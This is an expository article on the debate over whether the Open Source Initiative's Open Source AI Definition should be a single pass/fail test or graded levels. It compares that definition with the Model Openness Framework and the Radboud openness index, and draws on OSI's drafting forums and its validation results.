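# One Threshold or Graded Levels: The Openness Dispute in the Open Source AI Definition

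## The Open Source AI Definition and how it was written

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) sets out what a developer has to release, and on what terms, for an AI system to count as "open source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US non-profit founded in 1998, also maintains the older Open Source Definition for software. OSI drafted the OSAID with outside volunteers in 2023 and 2024 and released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. Under the definition, a system either is open source AI or is not. Some participants in the drafting thought this two-way test was unsuitable because AI developers release their work in pieces, and they asked for something closer to a scale.

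### The test for software

The Open Source Definition (OSD) lists ten criteria for software distribution terms. The current text, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), requires a licence to let anyone sell or give away the program, to allow modified versions, and not to exclude any person, group or "field of endeavor". For example, a licence cannot prohibit use in a business or in genetic research. The developer must also supply the source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Compiled code alone does not qualify, nor does deliberately obscured source code.

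The criteria serve four freedoms that the Free Software Foundation wrote down in the 1980s: to use a program for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. In early 2024, on *What exactly is Open Source AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Changelog, Stefano Maffulli described the OSD as a checklist for finding out whether a legal document grants those freedoms. Maffulli was OSI's executive director from 2021 to October 2025 and led the AI project. OSI reviews licences, not individual programs, and any developer can publish source code under an approved licence and call the result open source. A licence must meet every criterion, so OSI rejects one that meets nine but bans a single use, just as it rejects one that grants no rights.

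Maffulli's case for keeping a single threshold was mostly practical. He argued that legal departments, compliance teams and public buyers can move faster when a label has one meaning than when every company defines it differently. OSI also has no trademark on "open source" for software, only what Maffulli called "soft power". He pointed to litigation involving the database company Neo4j, in which, by his account, the judge treated it as false advertising to call software open source without an approved licence. Without a trademark, OSI needs a threshold that outsiders can recognise for themselves.

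There is also an argument from principle. The advocacy group OpenForum Europe, in its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, argued that whether people have the four freedoms has always been "a question to which we give a yes or no answer". That seems right for software licences, since a licence either grants a permission or doesn't, but it is less obvious for AI.

### Why AI is harder to judge

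A machine-learning model has no source code in the ordinary sense. Its developers write programs that filter data and train the model on it, and the training produces weights, the numbers that determine the model's outputs. People don't write the weights and can't read them as a programmer reads code. According to OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, when the project began, nobody had a clear answer to what the preferred form for modifying a model was.

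On the podcast, Maffulli sorted the components of an AI system, meaning the parts that a developer can release separately, into four groups: data, such as the training and testing sets; code for preparing the data, training the model and running it; the model itself, which consists of an architecture and weights; and documentation, including research papers, instructions and sample outputs.

Developers can license each component of an AI system separately, or withhold it. A contributor to *Recognising Open Source "Components" of an AI System*, a thread on OSI's forum in early 2024, gave BLOOM and OLMo as examples. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research project, had an open source licence on its code and a RAIL licence on its weights. (RAIL licences, short for "responsible AI", permit sharing but ban listed uses, so they fail the OSD.) OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, had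 open source licences on its code and weights and a RAIL-like licence on its training data. Meta's Llama 2 was further from being open source. Maffulli objected that its licence restricted use and that nobody outside Meta knew exactly what was in the training data.

Mixed releases like these provide some of the four freedoms more fully than others. Someone who has a model's weights and the code to run them can use the model and adapt it by further training, but may have no way to find out what it was trained on, and so can study it only up to a point. Much of the appeal of graded levels comes from such releases, which offer a good deal of what open source promises but not all of it.

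People in the field use the term "open-washing" for describing a system as "open" or "open source" while withholding components or restricting use. Companies gain goodwill from the label and may also gain legal relief. Announcing the project in *Now is the time to define Open Source AI*, Maffulli (2023) noted that one draft of the European Union's AI Act made exceptions for open source AI although nobody knew what the term meant.

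### The process in 2023

OSI had been collecting expert opinion through podcasts and panel discussions since 2022. In its mid-2023 announcement, it called for webinar speakers and promised a public consultation. A small first meeting followed at Mozilla's headquarters in San Francisco. The participants included Pamela Chestek, a lawyer who then sat on OSI's board. OSI's recap of the meeting, *Towards a definition of "Open Artificial Intelligence"* (2023), lists the participants' twenty-odd reasons for the project, including fighting open-washing and reducing confusion among policymakers.

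The group disagreed about how much training data developers should disclose, but came close to agreement on use restrictions. Several participants sympathised with the ethical aims behind "responsible" licences, but the consensus was that a licence is the wrong tool for enforcing them. One participant said that researchers working with people who have locked-in syndrome could not use the image generator Stable Diffusion because its terms excluded medical applications. The early consensus mattered for the later dispute because it meant that a model under a RAIL licence would fail to meet the definition, however much else its developers released.

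OSI first proposed to draft the definition through 2024 and finish in 2025. By OSI's account, its partners objected that this was too slow because the term was already being used and misused, and European regulators might write their own definition. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024 and attached conditions. The definition had to have the support of AI developers, deployers and users, and of people affected by AI decisions. It also had to come with examples of existing systems that met it, which ruled out a definition too strict for any system to meet.

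In late 2023 OSI and Do Big Good, a consultancy it had hired to run the process, held workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa, where participants rewrote the four freedoms for AI. OSI's *Closing the 2023 rounds of Deep Dive AI with first draft piece* (2023) reports that Maffulli, on Chestek's recommendation, struck the words "without any limitation" from the freedoms to use and share. People who could not travel complained that the workshops shut them out, and in early 2024 OSI moved most of the work online. It opened a public forum and held 21 town halls between 12 January and 18 October, fortnightly at first and weekly from September.

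### The working groups and the statement of 23 February 2024

In February 2024 four working groups began to ask which components a person needs in order to exercise each freedom. Each group examined one system: Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia (a language model from the non-profit EleutherAI) or OpenCV (a computer-vision library). OSI wanted variety, so the four included an open science project with a permissive licence (Pythia), another with a restrictive licence (BLOOM), a commercial release (Llama 2) and a system outside generative AI (OpenCV). The working group on BLOOM included Danish Contractor, who belonged to BLOOM's model governance group and had helped devise the RAIL licences.

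OSI's *Report from Pythia working group* begins with the question of what a person needs "to give an input and get an output from Pythia", which represents use. It then covers what a person needs to get a different output, which represents modification. Members then voted on each component in a long list. OSI took the list from the Model Openness Framework, a ranked classification of model releases by White, Haddad and colleagues (2024), but did not adopt the ranks.

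Two of the four groups had reported when OSI published its weekly forum update on the *Open Source AI Definition* on 23 February. In it, OSI asked whether the definition should "take a gradient approach", judging the openness of a model's components "rather than the whole of it", and gave the RAIL licence as an example. In OSI's summary, supporters argued that a definition had to consider components to remain relevant and applicable, while opponents argued that it had to be either/or because it is a standard for industry, academia and policymakers alike. OSI said it intended the definition to be "binary, a 'system' is either Open Source AI or is not", and also "applicable and useful".

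The question combined two ideas: judging components separately and placing whole releases on a gradient. Judging components separately produces a list of yes/no answers (code open, weights restricted), while a gradient ranks each release as more or less open. A person could easily want one without the other. RAIL is also an odd example of a gradient, because it lets a licensor specify which components the use restrictions cover but has no levels.

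OSI seems to have assumed a binary definition from the start. It published the working groups' combined votes on 1 March, a week after it had stated its intention, and the groups were voting on which components to require, not on whether to have levels. A binary definition also fits OSI's 25 years of running the OSD.

There is little written record of how OSI discussed levels of openness in the town halls. The forum post for the 23 February 2024 town hall links to slides and a video but has no notes. OSI's slides for the 31 May 2024 town hall cover reviews, schedules and training data but do not mention levels. OSI wrote in the weekly update that "this" comes up frequently in the town halls, but the remark follows a sentence about seeking endorsements and may refer only to that.

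### From votes to version 1.0

In OSI's *Report on working group recommendations*, the organisers compared each component's vote total with the average and sorted the components into five grades, from "required" to "not required". Code for training and for running the model, the architecture and the weights were in the top grade. Data preprocessing code was "likely required", and training datasets were only "maybe required". For draft 0.0.6, published on 10 March, OSI set the cutoff just above "maybe required", which excluded the datasets. On the forum, the organisers justified this by citing a large drop in votes at that point. In its later account, OSI called the cutoff arbitrary and described it as a working hypothesis to test in the next phase.

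Some forum members also objected to the sample, since two of the four systems had licences that could never pass. OSI replied that licences were irrelevant at this stage, because the groups only had to identify the parts.

In its drafts that spring, OSI tried to define what developers must disclose if they don't have to release the data itself. Draft 0.0.6 required "sufficiently detailed information on how the system was trained". OSI renamed this requirement "data transparency" in draft 0.0.7, in April, and "data information" in draft 0.0.8, in May. The May draft also required enough detail for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system with the same or similar data. The open source team at Amazon Web Services, where Julia Ferraioli worked on open source AI, responded with a list of concerns, mostly about data.

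From May to July, volunteers tested the drafts on 13 systems whose makers described them as open. OSI wanted to know whether a definition that did not require the training data would include Pythia and exclude Llama 2, Grok and Phi-2. Karsten Wade, of the consultancy Open Community Architects, was one of two reviewers for Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The work went badly at first. Most reviewers could not finish, and one said in OSI's *Initial Report on Definition Validation* that there was no "one and done" place to find a system's components and their licences. For one of Mistral's models, the organisers fell back on an existing openness index co-created by Mark Dingemanse, a linguist at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The index scores language models feature by feature. A few systems, including Pythia, passed.

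OSI concluded from these difficulties that it should keep approving legal documents, as it does for software, and should not certify individual AI systems. It published another draft in August and a release candidate in early October. For the final version, OSI required endorsements from at least five representatives of each of six groups: system creators, licence writers, regulators, licensees, end users, and people affected by AI systems they do not use. It announced version 1.0 at the All Things Open conference in Raleigh.

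### What version 1.0 requires

Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition grants the four freedoms in much the same words as for software: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works and inspect its components, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without changes. To call a machine-learning system open source, a developer must provide three things.

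- Parameters: the weights and other configuration settings, under terms that OSI has approved. OSI wrote "terms" and not "licences" because it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights at all.
- Code: the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under OSI-approved licences.
- Data information: enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This includes a complete description of all the data, unshareable data included, with its origin and how the developers selected, labelled and filtered it. It also includes a list of all publicly available data and a list of all data obtainable from third parties, for a fee if need be, with directions for getting each.

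OSI distinguishes data information from the data itself because some data, such as medical records, can be lawful to train on but unlawful to share, and it wanted open source AI to be possible in fields that use such data. How much data a developer must share is a little unclear. The definition itself calls for descriptions and listings, but OSI wrote in the FAQ that openly licensed training data "must be shared", and slides on the definition hosted by the OSPO Alliance (2025) list "the actual dataset, when allowed".

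OSI rejected the approach to components proposed in the forum thread. It applies the same requirements to a whole system, a model or a set of weights, so "open source weights" must come with the data information and the code used to derive them. Weights published alone do not meet OSI's definition, even under the most permissive licence, and version 1.0 has no lesser label for them.

Anyone applying the definition must still judge whether a description is "sufficiently detailed" and whether a rebuilt system would be "substantially equivalent", and two competent reviewers could disagree about either. OSI settles such disagreements about software licences when it approves or rejects a text. For AI systems, it has said that it will review only the legal documents, so whoever applies the definition must judge the data information themselves.

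## How a pass/fail test and a graded scale sort the same models

The OSAID works like OSI's test for software licences. A reviewer checks a list of required components, and the system fails if any one of them fails. The list had eleven required components when volunteers tested draft 0.0.8 in May 2024, according to OSI's update of 3 June.

### Three conjunctions, stacked

The Model Openness Framework (MOF) consists of three pass/fail tests, each stricter than the last, although it looks like a graded scale. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI branch, published the current text, *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024). It lists 17 components in three classes, and each class includes all the requirements of the class below it.

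- Class III, Open Model, is the entry level. It covers the model architecture, the final weights, a technical report or research paper, evaluation results, a model card (a fact sheet about the model), a data card (a fact sheet about the training data) and, optionally, sample outputs.
- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, validation and testing, the code for running the model, the evaluation code, the evaluation data, and supporting libraries and tools.
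- Class I, Open Science, adds a full research paper, the datasets, the code that prepared the data, weights saved at intermediate stages of training and, optionally, metadata.

According to LF AI & Data, a Class III release is enough to build a product or fine-tune the model. A Class II release also lets outsiders check the developer's benchmark claims, and a Class I release lets them produce a similar model.

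A model gets the highest class for which its developer has released every required component under an open licence, meaning one that permits any use. The scale therefore has a threshold at the bottom, and a model gets no class if its developer leaves out the data card or restricts what people may do with the weights.

White and colleagues write that openness has always been binary in open source, and they warn readers not to mistake their three classes for a gradient of openness. They use "openness" to describe licences, which are either open or not. The classes measure what they call "completeness", meaning how many of a model's components the developer has released. They don't always keep to this distinction (they also write of a model's "location on the spectrum"), but the rules for the classes mostly follow it.

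The main exception is training data. Class I requires developers to provide the datasets, but under any licence or none, so a model can reach the top class with data that other people have no clear right to pass on.

Developers, not the Linux Foundation, assign the classes. They use a website called the Model Openness Tool to list what they have released, check the licences and declare a class. Anyone who thinks a developer has overclaimed can file a dispute. *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a slide deck by one of the framework's co-authors at IBM, still describes the MOF as a "ranked classification system".

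### Adding up marks

Mark Dingemanse and Andreas Liesenfeld, colleagues at Radboud University, created an openness index that grades AI systems instead of passing or failing them. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) argue that openness is "composite", because an AI system has many parts, and "gradient", because each part can be more or less open. They assessed 40 text generators and 6 image generators whose makers describe them as open, and included OpenAI's ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed comparisons.

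For each system they judged 14 dimensions, including source code, training data, weights, scientific papers, licensing and access through a programming interface (API). They marked each dimension open (1 point), partial (0.5) or closed (0). An API that requires registration, for example, counts as partial. They linked every judgement to public evidence and ranked the systems by total points.

OLMo Instruct, AmberChat and BloomZ (a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions) ranked near the top. *How Open Are Open Models?*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists OLMo as open on 12 dimensions and partially open on one, which makes 12.5 points out of 14. For roughly the bottom third of models, the developers had released little beyond the weights. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all had models in the lower ranks. Stable Diffusion was the only image generator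 that did well.

A total behaves differently from a conjunction because strength on one dimension can offset a gap on another. Take two invented models and six dimensions:

| | Weights | Training code | Data description | Paper | Model card | API | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

Model A has a much higher total score. Under a pass/fail test that requires weights, training code and a data description, Model B passes and Model A fails, because Model A's paper, model card and API don't make up for its missing code. Under a simplified version of the MOF in which the lowest class requires weights, a paper and a model card, and the next class adds training code, Model A qualifies for the lowest class and Model B qualifies for none.

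Suppose each required component counts as 1 if it is available on acceptable terms and 0 if it isn't. A test that requires every component multiplies these numbers, so a single 0 makes the result 0. The MOF applies such a test separately for each class. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse instead add the numbers and also allow a component to count as one half.

The same thing happens with real models. Nature's *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open* (2024) reprinted part of the ranking, covering five of its 14 dimensions. On those five, Mistral 7B Instruct scores 3 out of 5 despite its closed training data, because its weights and API are open and its code and preprint are partly open. Llama 3 Instruct scores 1.

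A newer openness index, launched in December 2025 by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, goes further in this direction. OLMo ranked first at launch, with a score of 89 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Under the firm's *Openness Index Methodology*, a model with closed weights can still earn 2 of the 3 points for access to its weights if the developer offers an API.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse treat equal weighting as a choice, and suggest that someone who cares mainly about training data could make it count for more. High scores elsewhere would then offset a gap in the data less easily, and could not offset it at all if the data outweighed everything else combined. They also discuss dividing the total score into bands, like the EU's energy labels, or into just "open" and "closed". They call the two-way version a "gross oversimplification", and think judging a model by one feature,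 such as its licence, is even worse.

The OSAID gives a pass/fail verdict without adding up scores, and it considers much more than one feature, so neither objection fits it exactly. The objection about lost information does apply, since a model that lacks one component gets the same "fail" as a model that lacks nearly all of them. But a model can't pass the OSAID by accumulating points on the easy dimensions.

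The ranking has since become the European Open Source AI Index, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched in February 2025. It now has 15 features in three categories (availability, documentation and access) and also covers code, video and audio models. In the version of 27 August 2026, YuLan, Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo hold the first four places, Pythia is eighth, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 are near the bottom.

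The European Open Source AI Index also contains a threshold. Its criterion for the licence feature is whether OSI-approved licences cover the whole project, including the data. BLOOMZ can't fully meet that criterion because its weights are under a RAIL licence, but licensing is one of 15 features, and the model still ranks above OLMo.

Participants in the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI in New York in February 2024, worked on a framework for describing both a model and the larger system around it. They treated the Model Openness Framework (MOF) as one set of criteria that people could apply to such a description.

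### Five models under the two tests

The Open Source Initiative published the results of its 2024 validation in three groups, although its definition has only two outcomes. Its report to the board listed Pythia, OLMo, T5 (from Google), and Amber and CrystalCoder (both from the LLM360 project) as having passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon "would pass" if their developers changed the licence, which a pass/fail label would not show. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components.

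The Open Source Initiative's FAQ page, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, uses the more cautious wording "would probably pass" for the middle group and states that the results "are not certifications of any kind". The results are best read as a record of how volunteers applied drafts of the definition to the models of the time.

The table compares five models. White and colleagues state that the licences of BLOOM and Llama 2 are not open. The other three entries in the MOF column are inferences from the framework's rules.

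| Model | OSAID (OSI's 2024 validation) | MOF |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Passed | Possibly Class I, since the training data is public; lower if any required item is missing or lacks an open licence |
| OLMo | Passed | Possibly Class I, on the same condition |
| BLOOM | Did not pass; would pass with a different licence | No class: RAIL licence on the weights |
| Mistral 7B | No verdict; Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B failed | Probably no class: too little disclosed about the training data for a data card |
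| Llama 2 | Failed | No class: Meta's licence restricts use |

The two tests divide these five models in nearly the same way. The MOF distinguishes further only among models that meet its threshold, and BLOOM does not. Its weights are a Class III component, so a use restriction on them excludes the model from every class. White and colleagues call BLOOM "source-available", a term for work that people can inspect but not use freely. If BigScience had restricted only the evaluation code, BLOOM could still have qualified for Class III, at least on the most natural reading of the rules.

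OSI had used RAIL as its example when it asked whether to take a gradient approach. A total score would have given RAIL-licensed models the credit some people wanted for them, but the MOF would have given them none. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared BloomZ with Llama 2 and concluded that only BloomZ "can substantially claim open source status". The BigScience team had published the code for training, fine-tuning and running the model and had documented its data in detail, while Meta had shared only scripts for running Llama 2 and a vague description of its data. But OSI's volunteers, who looked at BloomZ's family of models, excluded it because of the licence.

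The Mixtral verdict shows that the two approaches can use the same evidence. When organisers at the Open Source Initiative (OSI) consulted the Radboud index, they used a single entry and ignored the ranking. OSI explained on the validation thread that Mixtral 8x7B failed because its data preprocessing code was not available under an OSI-approved licence. A model must meet every requirement to pass, so one such failure was enough, and nobody had to decide how open Mixtral was overall.

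Some of the passes rest on thin evidence. LLM360 certified its own models. Three of the four reviewers for Pythia worked at EleutherAI, which made it. The two Google employees who reviewed OLMo wrote that they "did not feel equipped" to decide whether non-software licences conformed to the Open Source Definition. The published results omit three systems that had reviewers (Arctic, OpenCV and Viking) and include StarCoder2, which isn't among the 13 systems with named reviewers.

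CrystalCoder passed OSI's validation, but in August 2026 the European index ranked LLM360's Crystal, apparently the same model or a close relative, just one place above Llama 3.3. The results may differ partly because the two tests measure different things and partly because LLM360 reviewed itself.

The validation also gives little idea of how reviewers would treat a model that described its training data thoroughly but didn't release it. OSI had argued for data information so that such a system could qualify, but every system that passed had released its training datasets, according to *The Open Source AI Definition used in the wild*, a thread on OSI's forum from the following year.

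### A borrowed list

OSI's working groups voted on a list from a pre-release version of the MOF, and their votes led to the checklist in the later drafts. Only the Llama 2 group could cast votes of minus one. OSI noticed this in September, removed those votes and got the same result. During the validation, a forum member, Jason Brooks, said he liked the MOF's classes and asked whether the definition would include them. He was told that the checklist was based on the MOF, but the definition would be "binary, not a range of open".

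Measured by code and data, the OSAID falls between the MOF's Class II and Class I. It requires the training and running code that the MOF places in Class II, and also the data-processing code that the MOF reserves for Class I. It requires much more information about the data than a data card provides, but not the full datasets that Class I requires.

The OSAID is looser on documentation and testing than even the MOF's lowest class, because it doesn't require a model card or evaluation results. A model could therefore pass the OSAID but get no MOF class because it lacks a model card. Another could reach Class II but fail the OSAID because its developer withheld the code that filtered the training data. Someone combining the schemes couldn't just draw OSI's line between two of the MOF's classes.

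In *Concerns and feedback on anchoring on the Model Openness Framework*, amanda casari, an OLMo reviewer who worked on open source and AI at Google, objected to the list borrowed from the Model Openness Framework (MOF). She argued that the MOF was not "agnostic or neutral" in how it groups and classifies the parts of a system, and that it reflected its creators' opinions about which kinds of intellectual property law apply to each part. She also said that the scheme didn't fit how developers release their work, and that as a reviewer she had been unable to reconcile it with what she knew of current systems.

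A participant from Japan replied that the OSAID used the MOF only to classify components. The legal test for each component came from the Open Source Definition, so the MOF authors' views on intellectual property didn't apply.

That seems a fair answer on the legal point. White and colleagues, for instance, hold that weights are data and should have a data licence, whereas OSI takes no position on what weights are in law. The reply is a weaker answer to the complaint about grouping. When every component is required, the way a system is divided into components affects what counts as a failure. The MOF treats training, validation and testing code as one component, so a developer who publishes the training code but withholds the testing code has an incomplete component. If these were three components and a definition required only the training code, the same developer would pass. While reviewing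 OLMo, casari and her colleague had run into this problem, and they told OSI that bundled items made it hard to find the legal document for any one component.

Maffulli defended the checklist as a working document that could change often, and said the principles in the definition should stay the same. Another forum member, Shuji Sado, proposed separating the two, as the Debian project does with its social contract and its software guidelines, and Maffulli said Sado might be right. The Open Source Initiative now publishes the checklist on a separate page and describes it as a learning tool and "not an operating manual" for evaluating open source AI.

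## The forum arguments for one threshold and for levels

Most of the arguments come from two threads on OSI's forum. The first was *Recognising Open Source "Components" of an AI System*, which led OSI to ask about a gradient in February 2024. The second, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, started in May, when Ferraioli posted the Amazon team's objections to draft 0.0.8. The discussion turned to levels of openness after Dingemanse joined.

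The second thread is mainly about training data, which is a separate question from the number of levels. Ferraioli wanted a pass/fail definition that required developers to release their data. Dingemanse also wanted the data released, but he preferred a gradient. Maffulli wanted a pass/fail definition without mandatory data. The fourth combination, levels without mandatory data, appears in the lower classes of the Model Openness Framework (MOF). So we can't infer much about a person's view on levels from their view on data, although the two questions are connected in one way, described below.

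### Would levels help open-washers?

Dingemanse thought a binary definition was easier to corrupt than a measure with many parts and degrees. He argued that if everything depends on one licence and one definition, they form "a single pressure point" for corporate lobbies.

Chestek didn't see how a gradient would discourage open-washing. She thought several meanings of "open source AI" would instead give companies "more surface area" for deceptive statements. Maffulli agreed, and said OSI had been fighting such claims for 26 years. His example was Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative, an early-2000s programme that let outsiders see some of the company's source code, often on restricted terms. More recently, he said, companies and venture capitalists had shared software under agreements that limit use and modification. All of them argued that openness comes in degrees and that their version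 was open source too.

Dingemanse replied that he wasn't proposing several meanings of the term. His index describes what each developer has released and withheld, and he didn't see how publishing that could be "playing into their hands", as Maffulli had put it. He expected Maffulli to agree that Llama 3 and Mistral's models were "at best open weights". He granted that a strict definition might be desirable, but predicted that companies would get around it, either by weakening it, as he thought had happened to "fair trade", or by switching to the looser word "open".

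The two sides had different kinds of scale in mind. Chestek's objection is strong against a scale on which every level carries the words "open source", because a company on the lowest level could then use the words truthfully, but it is weaker against a table that lists a company's missing components. A company could still advertise a good total from such a table, and Chestek found a similar flaw in the index. It had a single licence column for code, data and weights, so a reader couldn't tell which of them the licence covered. In her view, that encouraged companies to put an open licence on their weights alone, which was the practice Dingemanse criticised. She also complained that the index often used "open" to mean "publicly available", a standard by which, she wrote, every published book would be open.

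The Microsoft example only partly supports Maffulli. OSI already had a pass/fail test for software when Microsoft invented its own category, and Microsoft didn't need anyone else's scale to do so. The test gave OSI grounds to object but didn't stop the practice.

In an interview with FOSS Force (2025), Bruce Perens, an OSI co-founder who wrote the original Open Source Definition, pointed out that OSI's own first anniversary report on the OSAID still named open-washing as the problem. He added that most AI vendors, especially Meta, had not accepted OSI as an authority. A year is a short trial, and neither point shows that a graded scale would have worked better.

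### Credit for near misses

Dingemanse's main example compared BLOOM, which was well documented but had a RAIL licence on its weights, with Mistral 7B, whose maker released the weights under the OSI-approved Apache 2.0 licence and disclosed little else. Judging both by the four freedoms, he argued that Mistral's users could not properly exercise the freedoms to study and to modify. BLOOM's licence mainly limited the freedom to use, and anyone with enough computing power could train their own model from BigScience's materials and have all four freedoms. He wanted to count BLOOM as more open, "if only to incentivise" other developers to disclose as much.

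Dingemanse had at first gone further and defended RAIL on its merits. In its weekly update of 3 June, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) reported his view that nobody should be free to cause "oil spills in our information landscape" and that RAIL licences were useful guardrails. Maffulli replied with a link to a legal analysis of RAIL by Kate Downing. After reading it, Dingemanse wrote that he would have to leave some of his idealism behind, and he accepted that BloomZ might not count as open source by OSI's standard.

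Maffulli wrote that some systems would be "almost" open source AI, but they would all go in one pile "with a big FAIL stamp on", and OSI would not say that one was slightly better than another.

A pass/fail label most strongly motivates developers who are one step short of earning it, and gives those who are ten steps short little reason to take the first step. A total score rewards each step about equally, so it gives a company like Mistral some reason to publish its data-processing code even if it never publishes the data.

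As OSI's volunteers said in their validation, BLOOM was one step short of meeting the definition, but its makers had declined to take that step on ethical grounds. A forum member posting as zack described StarCoder2, a model that writes code, in similar terms. Its developers had done the technical work of opening up the training data and tools but had kept a RAIL licence on the weights, which he called "fully a policy decision". Developers who restrict use on principle probably won't change their minds to earn a label or an extra point in a graded system.

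One developer, the Allen Institute for AI, did take the last step that spring, moving OLMo's training data to ODC-By, a licence that asks for little more than attribution. When a member posting as spotaws argued that OLMo should fail because of the use restrictions on its training data, another member pointed out the new licence. Ferraioli agreed that OLMo would now pass even her stricter test. It is unclear whether OSI's drafts influenced the change.

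### The fear of an empty category

In the components thread, contributors objected that almost nothing would meet a single threshold. One asked what to call a model whose developer releases only the weights, under Apache 2.0. The draft had no name for it. This person feared that an all-or-nothing rule would do little more than declare that nearly everything was not open source AI. Another called the project "hopelessly impractical" and utopian in a way that the older software definitions were not. This contributor said that machine-learning companies were using "open source" to mean "public", and that OSI should concentrate on that and on the licences of whatever the companies released.

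Maffulli replied that OSI had not yet set any bar. He said he would recommend that the board reject a definition that no system met, or that only "small, toy, demo AI" could meet. OSI had tried concentrating on licences, he said, and the discussions had quickly ended in "it depends". When OSI told Meta that its model was not open source, it found that it needed a definition to cite.

The critic found this reassuring but replied that an empty category might be justified if developers were not releasing anything under acceptable licences. The critic was worried about materials that developers rarely release at all, particularly training data, and argued that OSI should not give up its principles to get the definition adopted.

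Some people outside the thread objected to Maffulli's assurance itself. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024), Bradley Kuhn, a long-standing free-software advocate, wrote that insisting that some existing system must pass was a fundamental flaw in the process, and blamed it for OSI's refusal to require the training data. A commenter on *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* also found the board's condition "questionable", but thought that existing models already satisfied it. The validation results partly support this commenter, since every system that passed had released its training data.

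The number of levels bears on the data question because a single threshold has to express what open source AI ought to be and also be low enough for real systems to reach. If those aims conflict, one must give way. A definition with several levels can require everything at the top, leave that level nearly empty for a few years, and still classify the rest. Maffulli's answer to the fear of an empty category was about where OSI would put the threshold, so it didn't really address this advantage.

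A single threshold also makes a model's status easier to lose. EleutherAI trained Pythia on a dataset called the Pile, which its hosts stopped distributing after a copyright complaint. Maffulli asked what would happen to Pythia if the definition required the data. One contributor answered that the preprocessed training data was still online. Ferraioli said that Pythia would fail her test anyway, because nobody had licensed the data. Losing a dataset lowers a model's score on a graded index by a point or less, but under a pass/fail rule that requires data, the model loses its status even though its weights and code haven't changed. Maffulli used the example to argue against requiring data, and it supports graded levels about as well.

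### Judging components separately

Several contributors to the components thread wanted to judge each component separately, rather than use a gradient or judge the system as a whole. They would have called a system open source only if every component was.

Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry body OpenUK, became the best-known advocate of a similar position. Gall (2024), in *The Open Source AI Definition*, reports the argument Brock made in a personal capacity. She regards AI as a market category, like "cloud" or "mobile", and says nobody thought it necessary to define "open source cloud". She argues that software is all source code, but AI is a mixture of things, and data and software raise different intellectual property questions. Lawyers, she adds, have warned for decades against mixing data and software licences. She said that if anything needs a new definition, it is the components.

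Tracy Hinds, then OSI's chair, replied that AI systems are neither software nor data. Hinds argued that the test should be the preferred form for modifying a system, which includes the parameters, the code and the data together, except data that is illegal to distribute. The reply has some force, because a definition meant to guarantee that people can modify a system must establish whether they have enough parts to do it, and separate verdicts on each part don't establish that.

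Brock held the same view a year later. She told FOSS Force that the existing definitions should apply only to the fields they were written for, with perhaps an "Open Model Definition" to fill the gap between software and data. She also said that the OSAID had invited competing definitions, and mentioned a Meta-sponsored report that contained its own definitions of open source AI and open source software.

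Some legal writers have come to similar conclusions. *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, a Wolters Kluwer legal blog post, recommends stating case by case which components are open and on what terms. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) go further than Brock. They call the open/closed distinction a "dangerous oversimplification" and count computing power and labour among the components of AI. They also say that more openness is not always better, which neither side on OSI's forum had suggested.

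### Which test is easier to run?

Ferraioli was the most sympathetic to levels of openness among those who wanted a single threshold. She liked levels "from an ideological standpoint" but thought them too complex "to administer, understand, and consume". She compared an AI system to software with many dependencies, where the finished program isn't open source if any one dependency isn't.

The Radboud index partly supports her view. Dingemanse said that his team had considered splitting the data dimension into description, availability and licensing, but was too small to do it. Maffulli had found cases where the existing marks looked generous. Pythia-Chat-Base-7B, a chat model built on Pythia, had full marks for data based on what looked to him like links to Google Drive folders, with no guarantee that the files would stay there. OLMo Instruct ranked first although its documentation didn't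 specify which versions of two datasets its makers had used. Dingemanse conceded that the survey covered data only superficially.

Ranking still requires someone to set boundaries between marks, and fourteen dimensions with three possible marks each have 28 of them. But a mistake matters less in a ranking, because one wrong mark moves a model's total by half a point or a point, while one wrong decision about a required component reverses a pass/fail verdict.

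The pass/fail test was also hard to run. OSI's volunteers had struggled to find the components and their licences, and would have struggled just as much if the results had been used for a ranking. Ferraioli herself complained that the draft relied too heavily on judgement. Her argument is more convincing when applied to the people who use the result. A buyer or a journalist can remember "open source" or "not open source", but probably won't remember what 9.5 out of 14 means.

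### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act reduces some duties for open source AI, and each duty either applies to a company or doesn't. Dingemanse largely accepted this argument for one threshold, writing that law and regulation "probably need that kind of clarity". His paper had suggested that a cumulative score could determine who qualifies.

Chestek, who had reread the paper, thought this brought the two sides close together. She assumed any such score would need a minimum on every measure, since otherwise a company could keep one component completely closed and make up for it elsewhere. She said OSI was doing the same job by working out the measures and minimums and stating them in words instead of an algorithm. She seems to be right, because once every measure has a minimum, the total can make the test stricter but can't qualify a model that lacks something essential.

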